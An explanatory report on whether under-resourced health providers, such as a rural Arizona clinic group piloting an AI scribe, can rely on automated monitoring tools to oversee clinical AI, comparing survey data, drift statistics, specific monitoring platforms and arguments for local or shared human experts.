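# Can small organisations delegate AI safety oversight to automated tools?

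## What oversight requires and what small organisations have

Oversight of an AI system means knowing what the system does, noticing when it fails, judging the failure, acting on it and answering for it. Much of this work falls to the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. A large hospital or a bank can assign the work to statisticians, engineers and compliance staff. Clinics, small hospitals, councils and small firms now run similar systems, often bought ready-made, but many employ nobody who can evaluate one statistically and technically. An organisation without such a person is an under-resourced deployer. Dashboards, automated monitors and AI systems that review other AI systems are meant to make up for this missing expertise. How far they can do so depends on which parts of oversight need a qualified person, and whether that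 person must work for the deployer or could work for a partner or the supplier.

North Country HealthCare, in rural northern Arizona, is a well-documented example. It runs 13 primary care clinics and two mobile units for about 55,000 people, and in some places it is the only provider, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Four in ten of its patients are on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and others cannot pay at all. In early 2025 the group was preparing to pilot an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* describes the attempt in detail. Jennifer Cortes, the physician behind it, hoped less paperwork would help keep clinicians in remote posts. She also had a safety reason, because colleagues were already using free versions of ChatGPT and of Freed,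 a scribe product, on their own.

The obstacles were mostly mundane. Clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost every day. The supplier of the group's electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patient files, was ending support for the version in use, and moving to a new one would take about a year. When staff began to write rules for AI, they found that their general data rules were weak and had to work on those first. The group had help from the Practice Network, a mentoring programme for clinics like it. A later Health AI Partnership talk, *The Little Clinic That Could*, describes how the group's Kingman clinic adopted the scribe and built AI governance "from scratch".

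### Six tasks

Overseeing a scribe, or any other system, consists of six tasks. They require different skills, so a tool that can do one may be useless for another.

1. Keep an inventory and logs. The deployer lists every AI system in use, with its version, purpose and owner, and stores what went in and what came out. North Country's list would have to include the free accounts that clinicians opened for themselves.
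2. Compute performance measures. Somebody, or some program, turns the records into numbers, such as the share of scribe-drafted notes in which a clinician had to correct a medication.
3. Set limits. Somebody decides in advance which value calls for attention, say two corrected medications per hundred notes. The right figure depends on how much harm a wrong dose does and how much checking the clinic has time for.
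4. Interpret a warning. The rate jumps from one to four per hundred in the month of the EHR migration. The scribe may have got worse, or a new template may be dropping a field, or bad Wi-Fi may be cutting recordings short.
5. Change or stop the system. A person with the authority to do so sends a clinic back to typed notes, or keeps the scribe for simple visits until the supplier fixes the fault.
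6. Answer for the result. A named person explains to the patient with the wrong dose on file, or to a regulator, what happened and why the clinic relied on the system.

Little of the later work is arithmetic, as a case from a much richer organisation shows. The University of California, San Francisco had an EHR tool that predicted which patients would miss an appointment, so that the scheduler could book a second patient into the same slot. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that clinicians there noticed that the tool's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and that when both patients turned up, each got less time. The health system chose flexible appointments, telehealth and help with transport instead of double booking. Counting correct predictions would not have revealed these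 problems, because finding them required somebody to read the list of inputs and think through how double booking affects the patients who arrive.

### The basic measures

Suppose a hospital uses a model that raises an alert when it scores a patient as likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over some months the hospital admits 1,000 patients. The numbers in this example are invented.

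| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No alert | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, is 80% (40 of 50). Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 20% (40 of 200). Both figures apply to a single alert threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold, it will catch more sepsis but usually get more false alerts.

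AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only how the model ranks patients, and does not depend on the threshold for an alert, a supplier can quote a respectable AUROC for a model that gives a nurse four false alerts for every true one.

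PPV also depends on how common the condition is among a hospital's patients. If a smaller hospital uses the same model and 10 in 1,000 admissions have sepsis, the model still catches 8 of them (80%) and still raises alerts for about 17% of the other patients, or 167 people. PPV drops below 5%, even though the model hasn't changed. This is the reason for local validation, which means testing a model on the deployer's own data and in its own workflow. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, makes a related point in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). She says that small and rural hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that developers may have designed for quite different patients.

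A tool that performs well at launch can also become less accurate over time because of drift, a change in the inputs or in their relation to outcomes. Drift can come from a new mix of patients or a new EHR that codes the same blood test differently. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Healthcare Dive that users of many AI tools have no visible sign of deterioration like the rust on a scalpel.

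None of these numbers can show that a model predicts the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that an insurer used to find patients who needed extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, which meant they had to be much sicker than white patients before the algorithm selected them for the same help. A model like that can pass every accuracy test that uses cost as the outcome. Nong says in Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025) that the fault was discovered only because outside researchers happened to get the data and analyse it.

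A scribe is harder still to measure because it produces text, to which the table above doesn't readily apply. The American Hospital Association's current survey form, AHA (2026), gives "sensitivity or specificity" as examples of accuracy for predictive models (specificity is the share of non-cases left unflagged, here 790 of 950). For generative AI, its example is "usefulness of generated text". A clinic first has to decide what counts as an error, and then somebody has to compare the notes with what was said during the visit.

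### What US hospitals report

The fullest figures on who does this work come from US hospitals. Every year the American Hospital Association sends hospital chief executives a survey on information technology, which they pass to whoever knows the subject best. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses two rounds of the survey for the federal health technology office (ASTP). It covers predictive AI, meaning models that score or classify individuals, for example by their risk of readmission. In 2024, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health record (EHR) systems, up from 66% in 2023.

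Use of predictive AI varied widely with hospital size, location and ownership. Among hospitals with 400 or more beds, 96% used it, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100. So did 81% of urban hospitals and 56% of rural ones, and 86% of hospitals in a multi-hospital system and 37% of independent ones. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% had models from their EHR vendor, often alongside others. Independent hospitals relied on the vendor about as much as system members did, but only 23% of them had built a model of their own, compared with 55% of system members. This matters for oversight because building and testing models require overlapping skills. Nong and four co-authors studied the 2023 round in *Health Affairs* and found that hospitals that built models also tested models more often, as Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for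 accuracy, bias* reports. They also found that 24% of hospitals using predictive AI relied on the EHR vendor alone.

Published estimates of how many hospitals evaluate their models differ. For 2023, Nong's team put the share at 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning performance that differs between groups of patients, while Chang and colleagues put it at 80% and 73%. Hospitals could answer the survey by saying that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models on data from the hospital or its health system, or that they did not know. The higher rates include hospitals that evaluated only some or a few models. When Chang and colleagues count only "all" or "most", their figures fall to 63% and 44%, almost the same as Nong's, so Nong's team very probably used that cut-off too.

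| Analysis and survey year | Models counted | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong's team, 2023 | apparently all or most | 61% | 44% | not asked |
| Chang and colleagues, 2023 | all or most | 63% | 44% | not asked |
| Chang and colleagues, 2023 | at least a few | 80% | 73% | not asked |
| Chang and colleagues, 2024 | all or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Chang and colleagues, 2024 | at least a few | 82% | 74% | 79% |
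| Everson and colleagues, 2024 | all or most | 66% | 53% | 53% |

The last row comes from Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. They used the same 2024 answers and cut-off, but their results are about five points lower, probably because they also counted hospitals whose models are outside the EHR. A third of the hospitals in their analysis did none of the three kinds of checking for most of their models.

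In 2024, some hospitals that used models did not know whether they had been evaluated for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%), or monitored (18%). Chang and colleagues appear to keep these hospitals in the total, which leaves only about 3% who said outright that they had evaluated no model for accuracy. Dropping the "don't know" answers would raise the share reporting any accuracy evaluation from 82% to about 96%. That would be wrong when judging oversight, because a hospital has already failed at the inventory if the person who knows most about its technology cannot say whether anyone has tested its models.

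The national rise between 2023 and 2024 was largely confined to hospitals that belong to a larger system. The share evaluating accuracy, apparently for all or most of their models, rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The share evaluating bias rose from 46% to 62% among system members and stayed at about 30% among independents. The 2024 figures for independents come from fewer than 200 hospitals that use predictive AI, so the small fall may be noise, but the gap between the two groups is far too wide to be noise. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, because a small hospital in a large system can truthfully report an evaluation that head office ran on the whole system's data, which may not show how the model performs at that hospital.

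These figures are all self-reported, and only about half of hospitals replied in 2024. They also show only that an evaluation took place, not how good it was. A hospital that checked one sensitivity figure against fifty charts gives the same answer as one that ran a full audit. Mark Sendak, who leads data science at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation and helps run the programme that supports North Country, is much more pessimistic. He told Fierce Healthcare that 90 to 95% or more of the country's hospitals and community health centres lack the expertise and infrastructure for AI. His figure is an impression, covers clinics as well as hospitals, and comes from someone who wants funding for technical assistance. But if he is even roughly right, much of the evaluation that hospitals report must be superficial.

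Use has since risen above these figures. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI. They describe the generative AI figure as more than double the 2024 rate, but the earlier survey counted only generative tools built into the EHR. By that narrower definition, use rose from 32% to 61%. The most common use, at 73%, was the kind of scribe that North Country wanted. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to have predictive AI after adjustment for other differences, but there was no statistically significant gap for generative AI.

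So generative AI is reaching small hospitals faster than predictive models did, but the evaluation rates above cover only predictive models. Everson and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Among hospitals that did none of the three kinds of checking for most of their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI in 2024. The AHA's 2026 survey form includes separate questions about evaluating generative tools, and the answers should eventually fill this gap. Meanwhile, Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that a $50 billion federal programme for rural health is about to bring many more AI tools to small hospitals, with little evidence that they improve care there.

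Lack of money explains much of the shortage of people. Community health centres had an average net margin of 1.6% in 2023, down from 4.5% the year before, according to Healthcare Dive. In the same article, Sendak doubts that many of them should hire a data scientist, because the salary is high and the post brings in no revenue from patients. Brown and Davis (2026), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, reviewed published studies and found that unreliable or scarce data was the most commonly reported obstacle, followed by a lack of data science expertise at rural sites. Even a newly hired expert would therefore have few cases to work with. Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals are left with two bad choices, either using tools they cannot validate or going without and losing whatever benefit the tools bring. Money does not guarantee good practice,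 though. When Nong interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres, she found that some had a standing committee that reviewed every tool, while at others a single person decided.

Center for Care Innovations' *Navigating the AI landscape for the health care safety net* reports a more hopeful view, that most organisations need no dedicated AI team and can train their existing IT, compliance, legal and security staff. This is plausible for keeping the inventory, having the authority to switch a system off and answering to patients, because these tasks resemble what such staff do with any other purchase. It is less convincing for calculating a positive predictive value from forty cases or working out why it fell. It also assumes that the organisation has these staff. North Country's chief information officer and compliance director both left after the scribe project began, and the group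 had a lawyer on contract for legal questions.

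## The case for relying on automated tools

A clinic group that has just lost its compliance director is unlikely to recruit a data scientist. The case for automated tools therefore requires only that they do better than what a small deployer would otherwise do, which is often nothing, even if they fall short of a qualified evaluator. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes existing monitoring of clinical AI as often manual, sporadic and reactive. It cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, so a small hospital cannot assume that the supplier is monitoring a tool either. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that even among US hospitals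 that monitor their models, most lack continuous drift detection.

Software can also check every prediction in the same way, even at weekends and during staff shortages. A doctor reviewing the same system by hand might audit only thirty charts a quarter.

Seth Hain, a senior vice president at Epic, a large supplier of EHR software, says that the most time-consuming part of validating a model is data mapping, which means matching the fields in a hospital's records to the fields that the evaluation needs. In an interview that UC San Diego republished, Hain said Epic had automated this step so that hospitals' data scientists need not do it themselves. Once somebody has written the mapping for one EHR, other hospitals with the same EHR can reuse it at little extra cost. Each hospital still gets figures for its own patients, as local validation requires. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026)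 argue in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* that one platform for monitoring several suppliers' products would likewise spare hospitals the cost of building a separate monitor for each.

Christopher Longhurst, chief medical officer and chief digital officer at UC San Diego Health, welcomes Epic's software but rejects the idea that the alternative is unmonitored AI. He wants Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, to require a governance committee at every hospital that uses AI in care. To hospitals that say they cannot afford one, he would reply, "Then you shouldn't be doing AI alerts." Defenders of tools can answer that patients also lose something when a hospital goes without AI, and that a ban may not hold. North Country's clinicians were using free chatbots before the group had approved any. This argument is stronger for scribes than for sepsis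 alerts. A hospital buys a sepsis model, connects it to its records and can turn it off, so Longhurst's rule is enforceable there, and a monitoring tool is justified only if it catches failures.

### From prediction to alert

A monitoring dashboard is software that computes and displays measures of a deployed system and raises alerts when those measures cross set limits. Suppose a hospital wants to monitor a sepsis model that scores each patient every 15 minutes. The steps below follow the documentation of Seismometer, Epic's free monitoring software, but similar tools use the same general procedure.

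1. Capture each prediction. The tool needs a table with one row per score, giving the patient, the time, the score, the model's inputs and details such as age and sex. In the sample table in Epic's *Getting Started*, patient 123 scores 0.5 at 8:00 and 0.99 at 8:15.
2. Join it to the later outcome. Another table lists what happened to each patient. Epic's sample has two entries for patient 123, labelled "SEP-3" and "CDC", apparently two definitions of sepsis. Somebody has to choose which one counts as the truth, and how long before the diagnosis a score may come and still count as a prediction of it.
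3. Compute measures by subgroup. The tool first reduces each patient's scores to one. If the alert threshold is 0.65, patient 123 counts as caught when the tool takes the highest score and as missed when it takes the earliest. Seismometer takes the highest by default. It then calculates sensitivity, PPV and AUROC for all patients and for groups of them. The sample settings in Epic's *User Guide* leave out groups of fewer than ten.
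4. Compare the results with a baseline, such as last year's figures or another group of patients. Seismometer's fairness audit divides each group's result by that of the largest group. With a tolerance of 25%, it accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25. If sensitivity is 80% in the largest group, a group with 64% still passes.
5. Raise an alert. When a figure falls outside the limits, the tool marks it on the screen or sends somebody a message.

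Once somebody has configured these steps, software can repeat them indefinitely. But configuring them involves clinical and statistical decisions. As patient 123 shows, one setting can turn a missed case into a caught one without any change in the model. Epic expects the model's developer to supply much of the configuration and the hospital to adapt it.

Outcomes also arrive late. A hospital cannot check a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days have passed, and some outcomes are never recorded. Many tools therefore also monitor the inputs, which are available immediately, for signs of drift.

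### The population stability index

One common measure of drift comes from banking. Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score, and medical researchers now use it to compare sets of patient data. The user sorts cases into bins and compares the share in each bin now with the share in a reference period:

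PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here q is a bin's share of the reference cases, p is its share of the current cases, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ is the sum over all bins. Suppose a hospital tracks the ages of the patients its sepsis model scores. The figures are invented.

| Age | Reference (q) | This month (p) | p − q | ln(p / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
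| 40–64 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.154 | 0.008 |
| 65–79 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| 80 and over | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.511 | 0.051 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.136 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a fall in one bin cannot cancel a rise in another. The PSI is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

It is harder to say whether a PSI of 0.136 is a concern. Under the usual rule in credit scoring, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes to Lewis, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change and anything higher a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2, so it would class a PSI of 0.22 as a significant change, while the credit-scoring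 rule would class it as small.

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) points out that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the PSI that chance alone can produce depends on the number of bins and of patients. It recommends a correction that Yurdakul and Naranjo published in 2021. If the reference period has n patients and the current one has m, the user multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m) and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which is a standard way to judge chance variation in counts. With four bins and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the limit is 7.81. If the hospital has 1,000 patients in each period, a PSI of 0.136 gives 500 × 0.136, or 68, which chance would be very unlikely to produce. If it has only 40 patients this month, the same PSI gives about 5.2, which chance could easily produce. By the same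 formula, a hospital that sees 40 such patients a month and alerts at a PSI of 0.1 would get a false alarm in more than a quarter of the months in which nothing had changed.

The correction is easy to get wrong. Treating the reference figures as exact, when they are also a sample, raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31% in Ba's example with five bins and equal samples. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not in the other, which could happen when a new EHR introduces a code that the old one lacked. Some users then merge bins or drop the infinite term. Ba prefers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

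This arguably supports automated tools, because one competent developer could build the right test into the software for every hospital that uses it. But according to Ba, the old cut-offs are still the norm in industry. Even a correctly calculated PSI shows only that the patients have changed. The model may work just as well on older people, so Dolin and colleagues want tools to test separately for changes in the data and for a fall in performance.

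### Three tools and the work they leave

Epic released Seismometer in May 2024 as its first open-source product. Users install it as a package for the programming language Python and read the results in a notebook, a document that combines text, code and charts. Corey Miller, Epic's vice president of research and development, said it was "targeted primarily at data scientists and clinicians" (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*), though he hoped that clinicians without a data science background could also use it. The user guide helps by explaining each chart in fairly plain language. But users must edit configuration files and collect fresh data each time they rerun the notebook, and according to the guide, the fairness audit is for "experts with a deep understanding of the model".

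Epic's AI Trust and Assurance Suite, the product whose automatic mapping Hain described, helps Epic's customers get their data into Seismometer. Some other suppliers share their instructions for extracting data only with licensed customers, according to Epic's *Integration Guide*. A clinic with another EHR may therefore get the free software without the automated data integration that is much of its appeal. Epic also sells many of the models its customers would be checking, a conflict of interest that has drawn criticism.

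Seismometer is still unfinished. As of May 2026, the latest release in Epic's *Changelog* was version 0.5.0, and Epic warns that updates before version 1 may break existing set-ups. Version 0.5.0 can read ordinary CSV files, which should make it easier for small sites to use. It also changed the default tolerance in the fairness audit to 25%, so the update could have changed the limit at sites that relied on the default. The software could not evaluate generative AI at launch, but in 2025 Epic announced that it had added a tool for assessing AI-written patient summaries to the wider suite.

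Vanderbilt University Medical Center built an AI monitoring system for its own use, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS). Peter Embi, who leads the project, coined "algorithmovigilance" by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the tracking of a drug's side effects after it goes on sale. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design process. The team held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, built a prototype, interviewed eight people about it and then had specialists look for usability problems. The system has an overall dashboard, expandable summaries and a page for each model. The study examined what people wanted from an oversight tool but did not test whether they caught more failures with it.

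VAMOS tracks accuracy, drift, fairness and how staff respond to alerts. In Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, Embi said that Vanderbilt can set limits for each measure and that staff might respond to a breach by investigating the cause, updating the model or pausing it. He called the system "a 1.0 version". Vanderbilt has since made it open source and formed a group of early adopters. Embi said that a member with more Hispanic patients may notice a fault that the others would miss and can warn everybody who runs the same model. Small clinics could benefit most from such warnings because they see so few cases. So far, though, the members Embi has listed include the University of California, San Francisco, Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham, all large academic systems.

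The AI Management System (AIMS), from the Toronto company Signal 1, is a more general governance platform. Inova Health, a large hospital system in northern Virginia, chose it to monitor both predictive and generative AI, as Jon McManus, its chief data and AI officer, explains in Healthcare Innovation's *How Inova Health Chose an AI Management Platform* (2026). AIMS can display a predictive model's PPV and how often its alerts fire. For a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, Inova wants to track how many drafts it writes, how many of those doctors use and how heavily doctors edit them. These measures do not depend on a later diagnosis, and a clinic could apply the same method to a scribe. However, a doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it is good or because they have not read it properly.

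| Task | Seismometer | VAMOS | AIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and logs | User collects the records | Displays the models that staff connect | Covers monitored tools; Inova manages its full inventory separately |
| Compute measures | Yes, for predictive models, when somebody runs it | Yes, in near real time | Yes, for predictive and generative AI |
| Set limits | User, with some defaults | Hospital's teams | Hospital, with help from Signal 1 |
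| Interpret a warning | User, with charts by subgroup | Hospital's teams, with detailed pages for each model | Hospital's staff |
| Change or stop the system | User | Hospital's teams | Hospital's staff |
| Answer for the result | User | Hospital | Hospital, with scorecards as evidence |

Defenders of tools can reply that suppliers could do more of the work in the middle of this table. Epic offers a standard monitoring template, and Signal 1 helps clients choose measures and limits. In both cases an expert still does the work, but does it for many sites and is employed by someone else. The saving depends on how much of that work can be reused at other sites. Tomi Poutanen, Signal 1's chief executive, says the software is the same for every client, but the measures and limits for each application are "very specific to a health system".

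Small and large organisations also have different reasons for buying a platform. McManus says that spreadsheets and good procedures suffice for 30 to 50 AI features but fail for several hundred. A clinic with five AI tools has few enough for a spreadsheet, but may have nobody who knows what to put in it. Duke Health has built a governance platform, SAIGE, partly for smaller institutions without dedicated resources for evaluating AI, according to its *Partnerships & Collaborations*. SAIGE emphasises traceability and transparency, which should help most with the inventory and with answering for results.

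### Trials of automated monitoring

The pandemic was a useful test of whether software can detect a large change unaided. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) treated 10 March 2020, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, as the start of drift. With an alert threshold fixed in advance, the monitor missed drift in 27 of 479 windows counted from that day, and in none of the 449 counted from 30 days later. The delay is unsurprising because each window covered 30 days, so the early ones still included many scans from before the emergency. A hospital could accept that delay for some models, but hardly for a sepsis alert. The study also explains that thresholds are difficult to set because the reference period is stable by definition and so contains no examples of drift to test them on.

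Luis and colleagues tested oversight more directly, although on stored X-rays rather than in live care. They installed their automated platform, FAMOS, at two large NHS trusts and ran 898 and 564 chest X-rays through two commercial AI products. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average. At the first trust, FAMOS flagged 78 images as unusual, and about 90% of these had a real quality issue, such as a badly positioned patient, an implant or an artefact. This is good evidence for relying on tools, since a radiographer can correct a patient's position without knowing any statistics.

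FAMOS also monitored whether the odds of the AI reporting each finding doubled or halved, which did not require confirmed diagnoses. It flagged only four such changes, and some may have been due to chance because the team ran many tests without correcting for their number. At the second trust, readers accepted the AI's output more often as the sessions went on. Without confirmed diagnoses, nobody could tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking its output.

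The study lost part of its results to a basic record-keeping failure. The platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and by the time the team extracted the second trust's data, the software had deleted what two of the three analyses needed. If that can happen in a research project at a major hospital, a small clinic could easily make the same mistake. The study did not evaluate what staff did about the warnings, and it leaves staffing needs and costs to future work. Some of its authors work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

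In 2024, Duke Health and University of Wisconsin Health, both members of the Health AI Partnership, announced a trial in which they would use Epic's suite to test and monitor models locally. The partnership planned to share the results with Epic to make the software easier to use at community and rural sites in the Practice Network, the programme that supports North Country. No results appear to have been published by December 2026. Researchers from Epic and the University of Wisconsin-Madison published a separate validation of the tool for AI-written summaries in 2025. Even a favourable trial result would not show how a clinic without technical staff would manage, since Duke and Wisconsin are academic centres that have such staff.

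These tools also appear to have no published tests at sites without data scientists. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after deployment, found that the strongest evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies in rich countries, mostly in radiology and other technically mature services. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), one of the few practical accounts, comes from the Mayo Clinic, where a specialist team has put 17 of its own algorithms into use. The claim that each extra site costs little is also untested. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a review written with Chinese hospitals in mind, drew mainly on evidence from large hospitals. It found that monitoring caught faults that staff could correct but also took resources. Copying the software to another clinic may cost almost nothing, but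 nobody seems to have measured how many hours that clinic's staff then spend on it.

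## The cases for local experts, shared experts and duties on suppliers

Seismometer, VAMOS and AIMS can all flag a figure as abnormal, but a person still has to decide what it means and what to do. People who doubt that tools are enough disagree about who that person should be. Some want each deployer to have its own expert on staff, some think many deployers can share one, and others would pass most of the job to suppliers and regulators.

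### Local experts

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, recently brought together health care leaders to compare how they monitor AI. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would soon be back in hospital, so that staff could step in early. A data science team checked the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, and found it above the usual standard for acceptable performance. The oversight committee then asked how often the model's high-risk flags were right, and learned that most were wrong. A care team working from the flags would spend most of its effort on people who were not going to return. If only one or two in ten flagged patients come back, IHI expects staff to learn quickly to ignore the flags.

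The case gives less direct support than it seems to for IHI's conclusion that monitoring needs people who can translate between statistics and clinical relevance. The missing number was the PPV, which Seismometer calculates, so a dashboard with a sensible template would have shown it from the start. The data scientists themselves had relied on the wrong measure.

Software cannot determine whether a PPV is too low, however. Suppose that the model flags ten patients a week, two of whom would otherwise return, and that a nurse phones all ten for half an hour each. If the calls prevent a quarter of those returns, the hospital avoids one readmission a fortnight for ten hours of nursing time, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile. If staff instead keep each flagged patient in for an extra night, with the same success rate, each avoided readmission takes up twenty nights in a hospital bed.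 The PPV is 20% in both cases. Only someone who understands that figure and knows what happens on the ward after a flag can tell whether the model is worth having.

The case for local experts rests on four premises:

1. Interpreting a warning takes judgement that nobody can write into software in advance.
2. That judgement depends on knowing the particular workplace as well as the statistics.
3. Someone on the staff will hear about problems sooner than an outsider and has the authority to act.
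4. The deployer can hire such a person, keep them and keep them in practice.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, raised the worry about practice in industrial plants and on aircraft flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, including abnormal conditions. Taking over from the machine therefore requires more skill than usual, but the operator has spent months watching the process instead of controlling it, and skills fade without use. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge mainly by using it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later staff would not have. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get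 to practise.

Bainbridge also supports automated monitoring, because even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do it, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several centres that offers some evidence that doctors' skills can fade when they use AI. Doctors at these centres began using AI to help find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Afterwards, the share of procedures without AI in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall, and the study examined doctors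 who used an AI system's advice rather than staff who oversaw the system.

Gan and Gan present a mathematical model in which skill declines even though nobody is careless. While an automated checker works well, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so an organisation that weighs costs against benefits gives its staff less practice. In their illustration, a better checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is running. When it first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organisation that had a weaker checker and kept its people in practice. If retraining begun at that point takes four periods to have an effect, and staff lose a tenth of their skill in each, the organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs. These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements, but the reasoning applies to any deployer that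 buys a good monitor and then stops checking by hand. Some regulators guard against this by requiring practice. To keep active status, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter.

Bainbridge's argument from practice supports having experts, but it does not show that each small clinic needs its own. A clinic that never had a statistician has no statistical skill to lose, although its clinicians may get worse at writing a full note or spotting a deteriorating patient unaided. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who start out with AI may never acquire such skills. If the clinic hired a data scientist to watch five tools, that person might go a year without seeing a real failure. Someone who covered thirty clinics would get far more practice.

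The case for local experts is weakest on cost. IHI describes organisations that assign a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional to each model. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) says that even a tool from an outside supplier needs an internal "technology owner", though some health systems give the role to ordinary IT staff. It also calls for a separate team to oversee the people who deploy the tool, with no shared members if possible. *Advancing Healthcare AI Governance* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2024) reviews 22 published frameworks and finds that many were written only for large academic centres. Its own scheme has five levels, and the one it describes as suitable for small practices is called "Initial / Ad Hoc".

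Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours, spread over eight to ten months. In the same article Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Yet at Stanford's rate, auditing five tools would take about 290 hours, roughly a sixth of a full-time year. A clinic without Stanford's data systems would need longer, and monitoring would take additional time. Even so, the amount of expert work may be less of a problem for the clinic than finding an expert to hire for a small fraction of their time.

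### Shared experts

Mark Sendak, the Duke data scientist who helps run North Country's support programme, has proposed a way to supply that fraction. In testimony to the US Senate, he called for a national "hub-and-spoke network" in which centres with AI expertise would assist places with few resources (Sendak, 2024). He said most US healthcare organisations depend entirely on outside EHR vendors for technological expertise. A hub would give these organisations advice from people who are not selling them products.

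In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, the legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) argue on grounds of efficiency that much of the work of evaluating AI should be "done once authoritatively" rather than repeated by thousands of organisations. They point out that hospitals do not test every doctor's competence from scratch because state licensing boards have already done so, but no such body exists for AI.

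On this view, interpretation needs an expert, but the expert need not be on site. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to divide the work. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report is doing real-time oversight, while someone who looks for drift across many cases is doing systemic oversight. The radiologist has to be there when the report appears, but the person tracking drift could work remotely for another organisation. This arrangement can work only if the remote expert can get the clinic's data and learn enough about its routines, somebody at the clinic acts on the advice, and somebody pays for the hub.

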